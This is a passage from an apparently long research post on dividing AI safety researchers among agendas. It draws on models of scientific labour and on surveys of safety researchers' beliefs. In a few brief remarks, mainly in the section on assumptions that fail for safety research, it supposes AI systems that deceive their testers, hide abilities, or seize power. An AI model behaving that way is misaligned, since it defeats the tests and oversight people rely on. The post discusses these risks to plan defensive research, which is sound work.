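The rule's main weakness is that evidence about which agenda will work doesn't affect the split unless it changes the best or worst case. If both camps became 95 per cent sure that present methods would hold, the rule would still divide the researchers evenly when the best cases were equal. The expected cut in risk would be five points, compared with 9.5 if everyone worked on improving those methods. The best cases are also guesses, and each camp has a reason to exaggerate its own. If the replacement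 camp raised its claimed best case from ten points to 40, its share would rise from 50 researchers to 80. People who want to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible therefore have little reason to use minimax unless they think their credences carry almost no information.

### Agreeing before anyone has control

Karnofsky offered a separate argument for diversification that does not require comparing worldviews. He imagined people with different values negotiating behind a veil of ignorance, before any of them knows how much money they will have. They might agree that anyone who ends up far richer than the rest will support everyone's favourite causes, up to the point where returns diminish. He guessed that ten times the money does twice the good, in which case a rich person who keeps the promise gives up at most half of the good they could have done, while the others gain far more. *Dividing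 Our Money Between Causes*, from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to split any winnings.

Suppose the optimists and pessimists each have an even chance of controlling where all 100 researchers go. Without an agreement, the optimists expect 6.1 points and the pessimists 5.5. Both would prefer a promise to split the researchers evenly, which is worth 7.1 points to each camp. This gain again depends on diminishing returns. If returns were constant, each camp would expect five points either way.

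The arithmetic works for disagreements about facts, but the ethical argument is weaker. Karnofsky made that argument for people whose values would stay the same however much they learned, and he contrasted such values with opinions, one of which would turn out to be right. A camp with a mistaken prediction does not have the same claim to researchers as a person with unusual values has to some of the lottery money. If the camps differ only over facts, negotiators who did not yet know which camp they would belong to should also want a way to find out which is right. If the optimists won control, keeping the promise would, in their view, give up two points of risk reduction. The added risk would fall on everyone a catastrophe could harm, most of whom had no part in the agreement.

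### Fixed shares and trades

The coordinator might instead give each camp 50 researchers a year. In a 2018 update on its plans, Open Philanthropy treated an even split between worldviews as a useful starting point but called it "a blunt and unprincipled approach to uncertainty". It wanted the shares to also reflect how credible each worldview was, how much was at stake if it was right, and possible deals between worldviews.

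Sempere's objection, that fixed yearly shares imply inconsistent relative values, holds even if the camps have no common unit of value. Suppose the optimists count the failures of present methods that their researchers fix, and the pessimists count the alternative designs that theirs test. In the first year, moving ten researchers from the pessimists' least useful places to the optimists would mean six more failures fixed and two fewer designs tested. If the coordinator leaves the shares alone, he or she treats testing one design as worth at least as much as fixing three failures.

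In the second year the figures are reversed, so the same shares imply that one design is worth at most a third of a failure. If the pessimists lend ten researchers in the first year and get ten back in the second, the optimists fix four more failures over the two years and the pessimists test four more designs. Both camps gain by their own count, so they can make this trade without agreeing on what a design is worth.

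One commenter replied to Sempere that diversification was not the cause, because a funder with a single worldview would have the same problem if it spent the same amount every year. It would fund weak projects in poor years and turn down strong ones in good years. Each worldview could solve this by saving or by borrowing from its own future budget. A training programme could likewise move places from one year to the next. But nobody can store a year of an employed researcher's time, so a camp with 50 staff and too few good projects has to lend them out, if they have the right skills, or waste some of their work.

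The same commenter supported trade but warned about worldviews that become more alarmed every year. Suppose the pessimists borrow 10 researchers this year, 20 next year and so on, and promise to return them when the danger recedes. By the fifth year they have all 100. This removes the protection that separate shares were supposed to give the field in case one camp was completely wrong. As a safeguard, the commenter suggested that a camp make concrete predictions about what would make it more or less alarmed, but admitted that this would take a lot of new intellectual work.

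The reason both sides want a trade also matters. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, contrast two people who swap an apple for a banana with two people who bet on the price of oil. The first pair have different tastes, so both can be better off. The second pair trade only because their beliefs are incompatible, so at least one is mistaken. Under the paper's test, a trade is sound only if there is a single belief under which all the parties would still want it.

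The loan of ten researchers passes, because the camps agree about how good the available projects are. A conditional deal is harder to judge. Suppose the pessimists get ten of the optimists' researchers if AI capabilities jump suddenly within two years, and otherwise give up ten of their own. The optimists think a jump has a 10 per cent chance, and the pessimists think 60 per cent. On average, the optimists expect to gain eight researchers and the pessimists expect to gain two, although the total number of researchers is fixed. If the camps only want more staff, the deal is a bet. If both want to prevent catastrophe and agree that a jump would make present methods less likely to work, the deal could be sensible planning, because it moves researchers to alternative methods when those look more necessary.

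Open Philanthropy considered similar deals between its own worldviews. One deal would increase funding for work on the long-term future if the risk of permanent civilisational collapse rose above a set level, and reduce funding if the risk fell below another.

Sempere's remaining worry was that the terms of trade would depend on how stubborn or skilful the negotiators were. Bargaining models illustrate this. Under one rule that Open Philanthropy mentioned, minimax relative concession, each side measures what it gives up as a fraction of the gap between its favourite outcome and what it would get if talks failed. The negotiators then choose the outcome that minimises the largest fraction. If a coin toss would decide who controlled the 100 researchers after talks failed, the result is 57 on improvement and 43 on replacements, with each camp giving up about 55 per cent of its gap. But if the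 optimists already controlled the hiring, they would get their favourite split when talks failed, so they would have no reason to give up anything.

A moral parliament, in which delegates for each worldview negotiate or vote, has a similar problem, since somebody must first decide how many seats each camp gets. The commenter did not mind that negotiated values were arbitrary, because there may be no true exchange rate between worldviews that value different things. That defence is reasonable when the choice is between helping hens and helping people. But the optimists and pessimists share a unit, percentage points of catastrophe risk, so a negotiated split between them can be wrong.

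### When the camps value different things

The argument that Coefficient Giving now finds most compelling, that some values have no common scale, therefore gives little reason to split researchers between these two camps. A related problem about methods may still apply. Open Philanthropy pointed out that some people distrust explicit estimates built largely on ignorance, and that a calculation using such estimates is not a fair way to judge their objection. A researcher who trusts only methods with a record of success might think the pessimists' 80 per cent chance of failure has no real basis. Averaging it with another number would not answer that objection. A guaranteed minimum for each camp could be a reasonable stopgap while the camps look for tests that both would accept.

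The philosopher Richard Chappell would also centre worldview diversification in philanthropy on questions like this. In *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking*, he argues that the usual worldviews rely too much on moral disputes that he doesn't find very uncertain, such as whether only humans count. He proposes three replacements: pure suffering reduction, reliable growth in humanity's capacities, and long shots with very large potential benefits. Choosing among them depends mainly on how far to trust explicit estimates and how much good people do after being helped, which he considers largely empirical questions. Commenters objected that his proposal would change global health funding drastically, and that many donors value saving a life for its own sake.

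Whether or not the proposal works in philanthropy, it suggests a better way to divide researchers, which is by belief instead of technique. A permanent share for sparse coding would protect the technique even after the reasons for using it had gone. Sempere made a similar point by imagining a world where a koala was the only animal left and a fund reserved for animals spent its whole budget on it. A coordinator could avoid this by reserving places for people who hold a certain belief, such as that present training methods will fail, and letting them choose the most useful agenda.

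In a discussion of *The train to crazy town*, Chappell suggests treating one's values as separate agents when they conflict in principle. The values of some AI safety researchers may conflict in this way. One camp wants to stop AI systems from seizing power, and another wants to stop people from using AI to seize it. They partly disagree about which is more likely, but even if they agreed on every probability, they could still disagree about how bad a permanent human dictatorship would be compared with rule by machines.

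Suppose the coordinator is equally unsure between two views, one on which a human takeover is ten times as bad as an AI takeover and one on which it is a tenth as bad. If the coordinator fixes the badness of an AI takeover at 1, the average badness of a human takeover is 5.05. With equal probabilities and the same square-root returns, 96 of the 100 researchers should then work on preventing human takeover. If the coordinator instead fixes the badness of a human takeover at 1, the average badness of an AI takeover is 5.05, and 96 researchers should work on preventing AI takeover. Open Philanthropy found the same reversal when it compared measuring in human lives with measuring in chicken lives. Better forecasts would not remove this reversal, so the case for separate shares is much stronger here than between the optimists and pessimists.

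These two camps can also undermine each other's work. Research that makes AI systems obey their owners more reliably may help prevent an AI takeover, but it could also give a would-be dictator a more dependable tool. Suppose each camp's favourite project produces five units of progress by its own count and destroys three units of the other's. If both go ahead, each is left with two units. If each has a second choice that produces four units and does no harm, both do better by switching, and neither has to accept the other's view of which takeover is worse. Each camp would still gain a unit by returning to its favourite project while the other kept to the deal, so someone would have to enforce it.

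## What do models of science say about dividing labour?

The coordinator in these examples can assign 100 researchers however a rule requires, but real scientists mostly choose their own topics. Since 1990, philosophers of science have built mathematical models of how a community should divide itself among rival methods, and whether scientists who choose for themselves would come close to that division.

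### Kitcher's chemists

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) argued that a community can be better off when some of its members back the less likely idea. One of his cases is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had seemingly rigorous proofs that no force was strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory anyway. Kitcher thought geology was better off with a few people working on drift than with none, whether or not du Toit was being reasonable.

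Kitcher's model concerns chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or they can guess at structures and build physical models of them. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so everyone uses X-rays. But in this case only model building could have worked, so the chemists still haven't found the structure.

Each method's chance of success rises with the number of chemists using it. In one version of the model, the chance is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *n* is the number of chemists, *p* is the chance with an unlimited number of them, and *k* sets how quickly the chance approaches *p* as *n* grows. Kitcher also assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

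Suppose there are 30 chemists, and *n* chemists have a 0.6(1 − e^(−*n*/10)) chance of success using X-rays and a 0.3(1 − e^(−*n*/10)) chance building models. With X-rays, ten chemists have a 38 per cent chance, 20 have 52 per cent, and 30 have 57 per cent. The last ten add only five percentage points, but would add 19 if they built models instead.

At the best split, one more chemist would add the same to either method, which means that 0.6e^(−*n*/10) = 0.3e^(−(30−*n*)/10), where *n* is now the number using X-rays. Taking logarithms gives Kitcher's general solution for N chemists:

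n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k = (3 + 0.69) / 0.2 ≈ 18.5.

So 18 or 19 chemists should use X-rays and the other 11 or 12 should build models, which gives a total chance of success of about 71 per cent. An even split gives 70 per cent, so the split can be quite far from the best one without lowering the chance much, as long as the chemists do not all use the same method.

The best split also depends on the size of the field. With these curves, the first seven chemists should all use X-rays, and the eighth should start building models. As the field grows further, the X-ray group should stay about seven people larger, so 100 chemists should divide roughly 53 to 47. Under the earlier allocation formula, the larger agenda would keep the same share at any field size. The results differ because Kitcher's curves have ceilings, so a large field can nearly exhaust its better method. Ceilings seem reasonable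 for a well-defined question like the structure of a molecule, but less obviously so for a broad agenda like iterative alignment, where there may always be another failure to fix.

### Credit as an incentive

A chemist who only wants to use the method most likely to give the answer will choose X-rays, even if 29 colleagues already use them. Kitcher compared such chemists with a community of egoists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize.

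With all 30 on X-rays, each egoist has a 1.9 per cent chance of winning. The first to switch to model building has a 2.9 per cent chance, because they have no competitors using that method. Others follow until 24 are using X-rays and six are building models, at which point nobody can gain by switching. The community's chance of finding the structure is then 68 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the high-minded chemists.

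Michael Strevens developed this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). The priority rule gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Strevens explains it as a way of allocating researchers. According to Rubin and Schneider's summary of the argument in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, scientists weigh a programme's odds of success against the credit they could expect from it, so promising programmes attract more people but not everyone. The rule works best when a second success would bring society little extra benefit, as when a second team finds the same molecular structure and mostly confirms what chemists already know.

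Prizes are less effective at drawing researchers to long shots. In the 30-chemist example, no egoist would leave the X-ray group for a method with less than about a third of the potential of X-rays, but the best split would put someone on a method with as little as a twentieth. One remedy is to give some questions more credit than they deserve, which Kleinberg and Oren show in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* can increase a community's total output. If the prize for model building were worth 60 per cent more than the prize for X-rays, the egoists would divide 18 to 12, which is the best split.

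Prizes can also fail when a method needs several people to get going. In another version of Kitcher's curve, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Suppose each method reaches its ceiling with nine chemists. If all 30 use X-rays, they have a 60 per cent chance in total and 2 per cent each. A 20–10 split would raise the total to 90 per cent, but a chemist who switched to model building alone would have only a 1 per cent chance of the prize, so nobody switches. Three chemists who switched together would have 2.6 per cent each, and others would then join them. Kitcher thought laboratory directors could solve this problem, because a director who changes method takes the whole group along. A funder could do the same for a neglected agenda by hiring a small team instead of one person at a time. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive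 labor*, also doubts that an invisible hand is enough to divide the labour, and points to the role of institutions.

In practice, researchers who come second still get some of the credit. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied 1,611 races in which teams of structural biologists independently finished work on the same molecule, usually a protein, at about the same time. The team that published second received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winner, or about 44 per cent of the pair's total. Sharing credit this evenly should make crowded topics less off-putting than they are in Kitcher's model, so researchers have less reason to move to neglected ones. But when asked, the biologists guessed that the penalty was 59 per cent, and people choose projects according to the penalty they expect.

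Credit also depends on who the scientists are. A highly regarded laboratory that beat a little-known one got 65 per cent of the citations, while a little-known laboratory that beat a highly regarded one got 46 per cent. Rubin and Schneider give the example of Grete Hermann, who found a flaw in a famous proof about quantum mechanics in 1935. Few physicists noticed, and John Bell got the credit when he found the same flaw about three decades later. Rubin and Schneider argue that scientists credit whoever they first hear about, so well-connected people get more credit, and that this can move the division of labour away from the best one.

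In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens considered how the incentive might fail. If scientists are biased towards a programme, the prospect of sharing credit with a crowd slows the rush into it but does not undo the bias. In the 30-chemist example, if the egoists wrongly put model building's ceiling at 15 per cent instead of 30, nobody leaves the X-ray group and the prize has no effect.

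### Followers and mavericks

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is and how many people are using it. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, gave their simulated scientists much less information. Their model represents a research topic as a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square is one approach, a combination of question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theory. Its height shows how important the things a scientist would learn there are. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, apart from two hills. The scientists know only the squares that they or their neighbours have visited.

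Weisberg and Muldoon compared three rules for moving around. Independent scientists ignore everyone else and try to climb. Followers prefer neighbouring squares that somebody has already visited, and mavericks prefer unvisited ones. In the simulations, mavericks did far better than the others. Four hundred of them explored 90 per cent of the valuable squares, while 400 followers explored 17 per cent. Adding ten mavericks to the 400 followers raised the total to 28 per cent, apparently because the mavericks opened paths that got followers unstuck. Weisberg and Muldoon expected mavericks to be expensive, since they cannot borrow other people's techniques, and tentatively recommended many followers with a few mavericks.

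Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found mistakes in the original code for two of the three rules. The code used "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than", so a follower on flat ground would step onto a new square, treat its previous square as an approach worth following, and keep moving back and forth between the two for ever. The independent scientists stood still 98 per cent of the time on flat ground. The table compares the original and corrected results for groups of ten. The averages cover only the runs in which the group found both peaks.

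| Rule | Runs that found both peaks: original | Corrected | Average number of cycles: original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | 100% | 6,075 | 107 |
| Follower | 0% | 79% | none succeeded | 123 |
| Maverick | 99% | 75% | 80 | 121 |

The benefit of mixing also disappeared when Alexander and colleagues counted the two groups separately. The 100 followers explored 23 per cent of the valuable squares without any mavericks and 21 per cent with 50 mavericks among them, so the mixed group's extra progress came entirely from the mavericks' exploring.

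They then wrote a single rule under which each scientist turns away from anyone who gets too close. A hundred scientists who all followed it typically found both peaks in 37 cycles, while the same number of mavericks or followers took between 50 and 60. This matters for worldview diversification because it suggests that a field might cover many agendas even if its members held the same beliefs, provided they paid attention to where others were working. The simulation doesn't show whether people would do good work on agendas they thought unlikely to succeed, because its scientists never become discouraged.

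Johanna Thoma reached a more favourable conclusion about mixing in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (2015). She thought the original model was implausible in letting scientists see and move only to neighbouring squares, so in her version they can move further. Explorers look for approaches unlike their colleagues', while extractors look for approaches similar but not identical to existing work. A mixture of the two does better than either alone, unless the scientists are too inflexible in choosing projects or know too little about one another's research. Real scientists face a penalty for changing topic, which suggests that the flexibility condition is hard to meet.

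The benefit of copying other researchers also depends on the shape of the landscape. Alexander and colleagues tried a model in which an approach is a long list of yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice can depend on several others. When those values were random, copying other people's improvements made almost no difference to how good the final approaches were. Copying sped up progress when similar approaches had similar values. Nobody knows which kind of landscape AI safety research has. Its camps would probably also disagree about how valuable each approach is, and a model that gives each approach a single agreed value leaves out that disagreement.

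### How fast communication can end disagreement

Kevin Zollman's models show how scientists' beliefs change as results come in. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg 2010) describes a version in which scientists want to know, for instance, whether acid or bacteria cause stomach ulcers. They start with different credences, run experiments that give noisy results, and update on their own data and that of colleagues they are connected to. In some runs each scientist talks to only two others, so that the group forms a ring, while in others everyone talks to everyone.

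The ring reached the truth more often than the fully connected group, which more often settled on a wrong answer and stopped learning. When the fully connected group did reach the truth, it was about five times as fast.

For example, suppose an old treatment is known to work half the time, and a new one really works 55 per cent of the time. Ten researchers each try the new treatment on ten patients, and anyone whose evidence makes it look worse than the old one stops studying it. A researcher who sees only their own ten results has a 26 per cent chance of being misled. If the ten pool their data, each is better informed, and the chance falls to about 13 per cent. But if the pooled results are misleading, all ten stop, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If they work separately, the chance that all ten stop is around one in a million.

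The effect depends on the problem being hard. If the new treatment worked 70 per cent of the time, the pooled data would almost never point the wrong way. Robustness tests by Rosenstock and colleagues in 2017 and by Frey and Šešelja in 2020 also found that sharing less helped only when the problem was especially difficult, according to *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (Michelini and Osorio, 2025).

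AI safety has some problems of this kind, since a small difference between two training methods may be hard to detect but could matter greatly in a stronger system. Zollman's result is still a poor reason to keep results secret. The ring is slower, and a field could get the same protection by sharing all its data and keeping a few people on an agenda after the first disappointing results.

### When scientists judge the same work differently

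In all these models, scientists who have the same evidence agree about how good an approach is. Michelini and Osorio dropped that assumption. One of their examples is climate modelling, where some scientists want to predict global averages and others want to simulate the climate of a region. The two groups can study the same climate model, agree on what it does, and still rate it differently. Michelini and Osorio call this evaluative diversity, and they limit the term to cases where all the standards are legitimate.

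An approach in their simulation is a string of design choices, each with two options, so ten choices give 1,024 possible approaches. A scientist gives each choice a score between 0 and 1, and the approach's overall score is the average. In the main version, each choice's score depends on five of the other choices, so changing one choice can change the scores of others. This produces a rugged landscape with many low peaks where a scientist can get stuck.

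Michelini and Osorio set the amount of disagreement with a number *d*, which is the probability that any given item the scientists score is controversial. If an item is controversial, the scientists fall into groups that score it differently. Otherwise they all give it the same score. Everyone therefore sees the same landscape when *d* is 0 and may disagree about everything when it is 1, though Michelini and Osorio doubt that real communities often go above 0.7. Another setting caps the number of rival scores that a controversial item can have.

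At each step, a scientist changes one design choice and keeps the change only if it raises her own score for the approach. She then looks at the approaches her contacts have shared and adopts the one she rates highest if it beats her own. Her contacts may be everyone in the community or only two neighbours on a ring. Under partial sharing, scientists share only the approach they are using. Under total sharing, they also share the one they have just tried, even if they rejected it. The main simulations have 30 scientists and last 150 steps, and Michelini and Osorio ran each setting 500 times. They measured a community's success by the average score its members gave the approaches they ended up with.

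Uniform communities behaved much as in Zollman's work. When everyone could talk to everyone, they quickly agreed on a mediocre approach, while those connected in a ring did better in the long run. Sharing rejected approaches made hardly any difference, because an approach that one scientist rejects is no use to a colleague with the same standards.

Diverse communities needed the opposite arrangement. Their members explored more approaches, since each was climbing a different landscape, but they had little use for one another's favourites. They benefited from hearing about approaches that their colleagues had tried and rejected. Suppose one scientist tries an approach, finds that it scores badly by her standards, and returns to her old one. A second scientist would value it above any other available approach, but hears of it only if the first reports her failures. Michelini and Osorio call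 this proxy serendipity. The ring works badly here because an idea passes along a chain of people only if each of them likes it enough to adopt it, so one uninterested colleague can stop it.

Diverse communities with everyone connected and total sharing ended up more satisfied than uniform communities on a ring once *d* was above about 0.3. That threshold depends on the other settings. At *d* = 0.3, the uniform community did better if controversial items had only two rival scores, but the diverse one did better if they could have up to ten. Diversity also helped more on complex problems, where a uniform group is likely to get stuck on the same low peak. However, the uniform communities were well ahead for roughly the first 30 or 40 steps, and diverse scientists did worse than uniform ones if they shared only their favourites with two neighbours.

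These results assume that success means satisfying each scientist's own standards. Michelini and Osorio also picked one scientist at random from each community, treated that person's standards as the only correct ones, and scored everyone by them. Under this scoring, diverse communities never beat uniform ones, and the more diverse they were, the worse they did.

Most of the AI safety camps described so far are closer to this second case, because they want to prevent the same catastrophe and disagree about how to prevent it. An optimist who is pleased with a training method that later fails has failed by their own standard too. The favourable result better fits the disagreement between people who most fear an AI takeover and people who most fear a human one. The fit is still imperfect, because those two groups can undermine each other, while in the simulation nobody's success makes anyone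 else worse off.

The unfavourable result is weaker evidence against diversity than it looks. In a uniform community everyone shares the chosen scientist's standards, so the whole group is right by construction, and diversity can only add people who are wrong. Suppose instead that a funder doesn't know which of five sets of standards is correct, and each is equally likely to be. A uniform field has a one-in-five chance that all its members are right, while a field divided equally among the five is certain to have a fifth of its members right. The average number of people using the correct standards is the same in both cases.

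The divided field does much better than the other if the correct fifth find a good approach and the other scientists can then recognise it and take it up. If nobody can tell which fifth was correct, much of that advantage disappears. Michelini and Osorio's average does not capture this, because it counts every scientist's final choice equally, regardless of whether one good discovery would have been enough for everybody.

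### Assumptions that fail for safety research

Kitcher assumed that chemists can recognise a correct answer when a method delivers one. When he extended his model from methods to theories, he made the "very optimistic assumption" that a theory which overcomes all its difficulties is true. Safety researchers cannot rely on either assumption. A method for keeping a much stronger system safe may pass every test that people can run on present systems but fail later. A deceptive system may pass the tests because it is deceptive.

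The 30-chemist example can show how this affects a reward system. Suppose the X-ray group are researchers refining current training methods, the model builders are researchers looking for replacements, and half of the refiners' apparent successes are false, though nobody can tell which. Refinement's chance of real success then cannot exceed 30 per cent, the same limit as for replacement, so the best split is 15 researchers on each, which gives a 47 per cent chance of a real success. But researchers who compete for credit respond to apparent success, so 24 still choose refinement and 6 choose replacement. That split lowers the chance of a real success to 41 per cent. It also creates a 27 per cent chance that the field adopts a method that does not work, which could be worse than having no method if it persuades a developer to go ahead.

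The priority rule also works poorly for safeguards that are used in combination. Strevens points out in *Herding and the quest for credit* that two cures for the same disease may do more good together than either does alone, if they help partly different patients. A second way of detecting deceptive models could be valuable for the same reason, but researchers who expect most of the credit to go to the first detector have too little reason to build another.

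Much useful safety work may earn no credit. Scientists seldom report failed attempts because they expect little recognition for them, and Michelini and Osorio discuss rewarding people for how much they contribute to others' successes. Research into whether the problem is solvable has a similar difficulty, since its most important result might be that other people's work can't succeed. But a language model that gives better answers earns its makers praise and revenue immediately, whether or not the training method would work on a stronger system.

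The models also assume that scientists have plenty of time and can move easily. In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulation, research uses no resources and every scientist is free to move in every cycle. Even so, the diverse communities that did best in the long run started out behind uniform ones. If AI safety has time for only a few rounds of research before the systems that matter arrive, uniform groups may still be ahead at that point.

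Kitcher's chemists agree about how promising the two methods are, so it takes a prize to divide them between the methods. Kitcher defended this assumption of agreement as an idealisation of scientists' rough sense that too many or too few people are using a method. Safety researchers disagree about which approach is more promising. If 70 of them favour refinement and 30 favour replacements, and each works on what looks best, they will split 70 to 30 without a prize. This gives the field some diversity, but the proportions depend on how many people hold each belief, not on what one more researcher would add.

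## What do safety researchers believe, and where do they work?

Nobody seems to have published a sizable survey that records both each safety researcher's views on the main cruxes and the agenda they work on, which is what comparing beliefs with work would require. The available data are a handful of partial surveys of beliefs, which differ in their questions and in how they found respondents, and two rough headcounts.

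### The leaders' survey of February 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risks, such as human extinction. In February 2026, before that year's Summit, the organisers asked attendees about risk, timelines and priorities, and 59 people let them publish their answers.

Respondents put the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 at anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent. The median was 25 per cent, the middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent, and nine people said 70 per cent or more. Part of this range comes from respondents interpreting the question differently, though that is unlikely to explain all of it. One respondent put extinction itself below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, while another did not count a future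 as disempowerment if human preferences kept a major influence on it.

Respondents agreed much more about when AGI would arrive. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate over 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy, even if no one used it that way. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of this by 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was just −0.25. Differences in timelines therefore account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in risk estimates, so a belief map that covered only one of the two would reveal very little about the other.

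The organisers also asked whether various areas should get more or fewer resources "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Work on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted it to get more. Work on AI systems that seize power for themselves averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for this work, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer.

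The date of AGI therefore looks like a crux for how much to spend on misalignment. The survey cannot confirm this, because it does not show whether people who change their view of the date also change their view of the spending. Respondents could simply have picked up both opinions from the people they spend time with.

Attendees could also name up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15 per cent chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14. Advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. An attendee could consider technical research the most valuable kind of work and still leave it out because it already has more people than the other sub-fields. The question was also about technical research as a whole, so the answers don't show how attendees would divide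 technical researchers among agendas.

### Who was in the room

When the organisers published these results as the views of leaders and key thinkers, a critic called the group an echo chamber. The critic argued that the organisers had chosen people partly for sharing an outlook common in the effective altruism movement and at two of its shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. High-status members of that circle had written memos urging more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and the organisers had put those memos high on the reading list. When the organisers then polled the attendees, they also favoured more work on it. The critic guessed that the people invited represent perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

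One of the organisers accepted much of this. Some of the talks and most popular memos had stressed human takeover, and some people had read those memos before answering. But the organisers had soon started ranking memos by attendees' votes, and attendees had voted heavily for memos on this theme. Disagreement about resources had been one reason for running the survey, which meant that many people must have thought about it beforehand. The organiser also thought many had probably answered before opening any memos, but did not have the full data. Comparing early answers with late ones would be a simple way to check whether the memos had influenced people.

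The invitations probably matter more than the memos. Suppose the critic is right that the circle makes up 30 per cent of the field. Suppose also that the respondents represent the circle perfectly, so that about 73 per cent of it wants more work on human takeover. The survey alone then shows only that the share in the whole field is between 22 per cent, if nobody outside the circle agrees, and 92 per cent, if everybody does.

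Another commenter listed five groups that care about existential risk but do not belong to this circle: the people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, those around the campaign group Pause AI, academic machine learning researchers, people who study dangers from politics or from many interacting agents, and the people around Anthropic. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented at the Summit. The commenter would judge the Summit by whether the organisers had invited each group's few strongest critics of the consensus, and guessed that it would get a middling score.

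Adding the missing groups might widen the spread of risk estimates while hardly moving the median, because campaigners for a pause would presumably raise the estimates and many academics would lower them. Timelines would probably lengthen, because people who expect AGI in 2100 have little reason to become leaders in AI safety. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 authors from leading AI venues, the middle half of the answers about full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120, compared with the Summit's 2031 to 2036. The survey came over two years earlier and asked about automating everything instead of 90 per cent of roles, which must explain some of the gap, but the difference in who answered surely explains some of it too.

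The critic also found the question about resources ambiguous. Some attendees may have read it as asking whether each area should grow, and others as asking how to redistribute a fixed total. A respondent who wanted spending on misaligned AI to double and spending on human takeover to triple would answer "more" for misaligned AI on the first reading and "less" on the second. An average of −0.14 is therefore weak evidence that the attendees wanted anyone to stop working on misaligned AI.

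### What researchers think of the agendas

The largest sample of safety researchers' opinions about the agendas themselves is from 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, who ran the survey for AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked alignment ideas, found almost all of their respondents by posting on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. Most respondents were under 30, and men outnumbered women by about nine to one.

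These researchers were most excited about interpretability and about evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. They were less excited about ways of correcting present models, such as removing deception or fine-tuning, less still about plans to have AI solve the problem, and least about theory. But they generally did not think that alignment research was on track to succeed, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

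Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers favour evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious, and that the field has settled on a local optimum. This is a guess, and it favours their company, which specialises in neglected approaches. The researchers' answers are consistent without this explanation, because someone can sensibly prefer interpretability to theory for their own career and still wish that others would work on neglected areas.

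The survey also asked people to predict their colleagues' answers. Respondents correctly predicted which agendas others would favour, but they were wrong about timelines. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but most thought the field in general did. They also expected colleagues to see safety and capabilities research as incompatible, but most did not. Mistakes like these could affect staffing when researchers try to fill gaps on their own. Someone who chose a slow, theoretical agenda in 2024 because everybody else seemed to be preparing for AGI by 2029 would have been responding to a belief that most colleagues did not hold.

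A later survey, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), came closer to measuring marginal value. It listed 105 areas of technical research, and experts scored each from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability. The importance score is how far experts agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning over 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability score is how far they agreed that spending another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" is the product of its two average scores, with a maximum of 25.

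Six of the ten most promising areas involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and monitoring of AI agents ranked fourth. Topics in traditional machine learning theory ranked at the bottom. That theory covers questions such as why very large networks learn as well as they do, so its low rank is only weak evidence about work like the learning-theoretic agenda.

A few more ratings could change the order of the areas. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 took part, and the survey encouraged them to score only areas they knew. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow, and all gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, its promise score would have fallen from 21.25 to about 19.1, placing it joint fourth. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. The best-supported result is for detecting abilities that a model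 hides or that nobody has measured, which sixteen people scored and which still had a promise score of 18.6.

The limit of two years and $10 million also counts against slow work. Eliciting latent knowledge, which means extracting information that a model has learned but does not output, scored 4.25 for importance but only 3.25 for tractability. Someone could reasonably ignore the lower score if they expect AGI in 2045, but not if they expect it in 2028. A planner who used scores like these would also be adopting the assumption about time built into them.

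In the summer of 2026, a group called Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and, separately, a panel of 14 researchers how much they agreed with statements about alignment controversies. CaML's *what is the alignment community thinking* gives the results on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). The forum's readers cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements, an average of just under 100 per statement.

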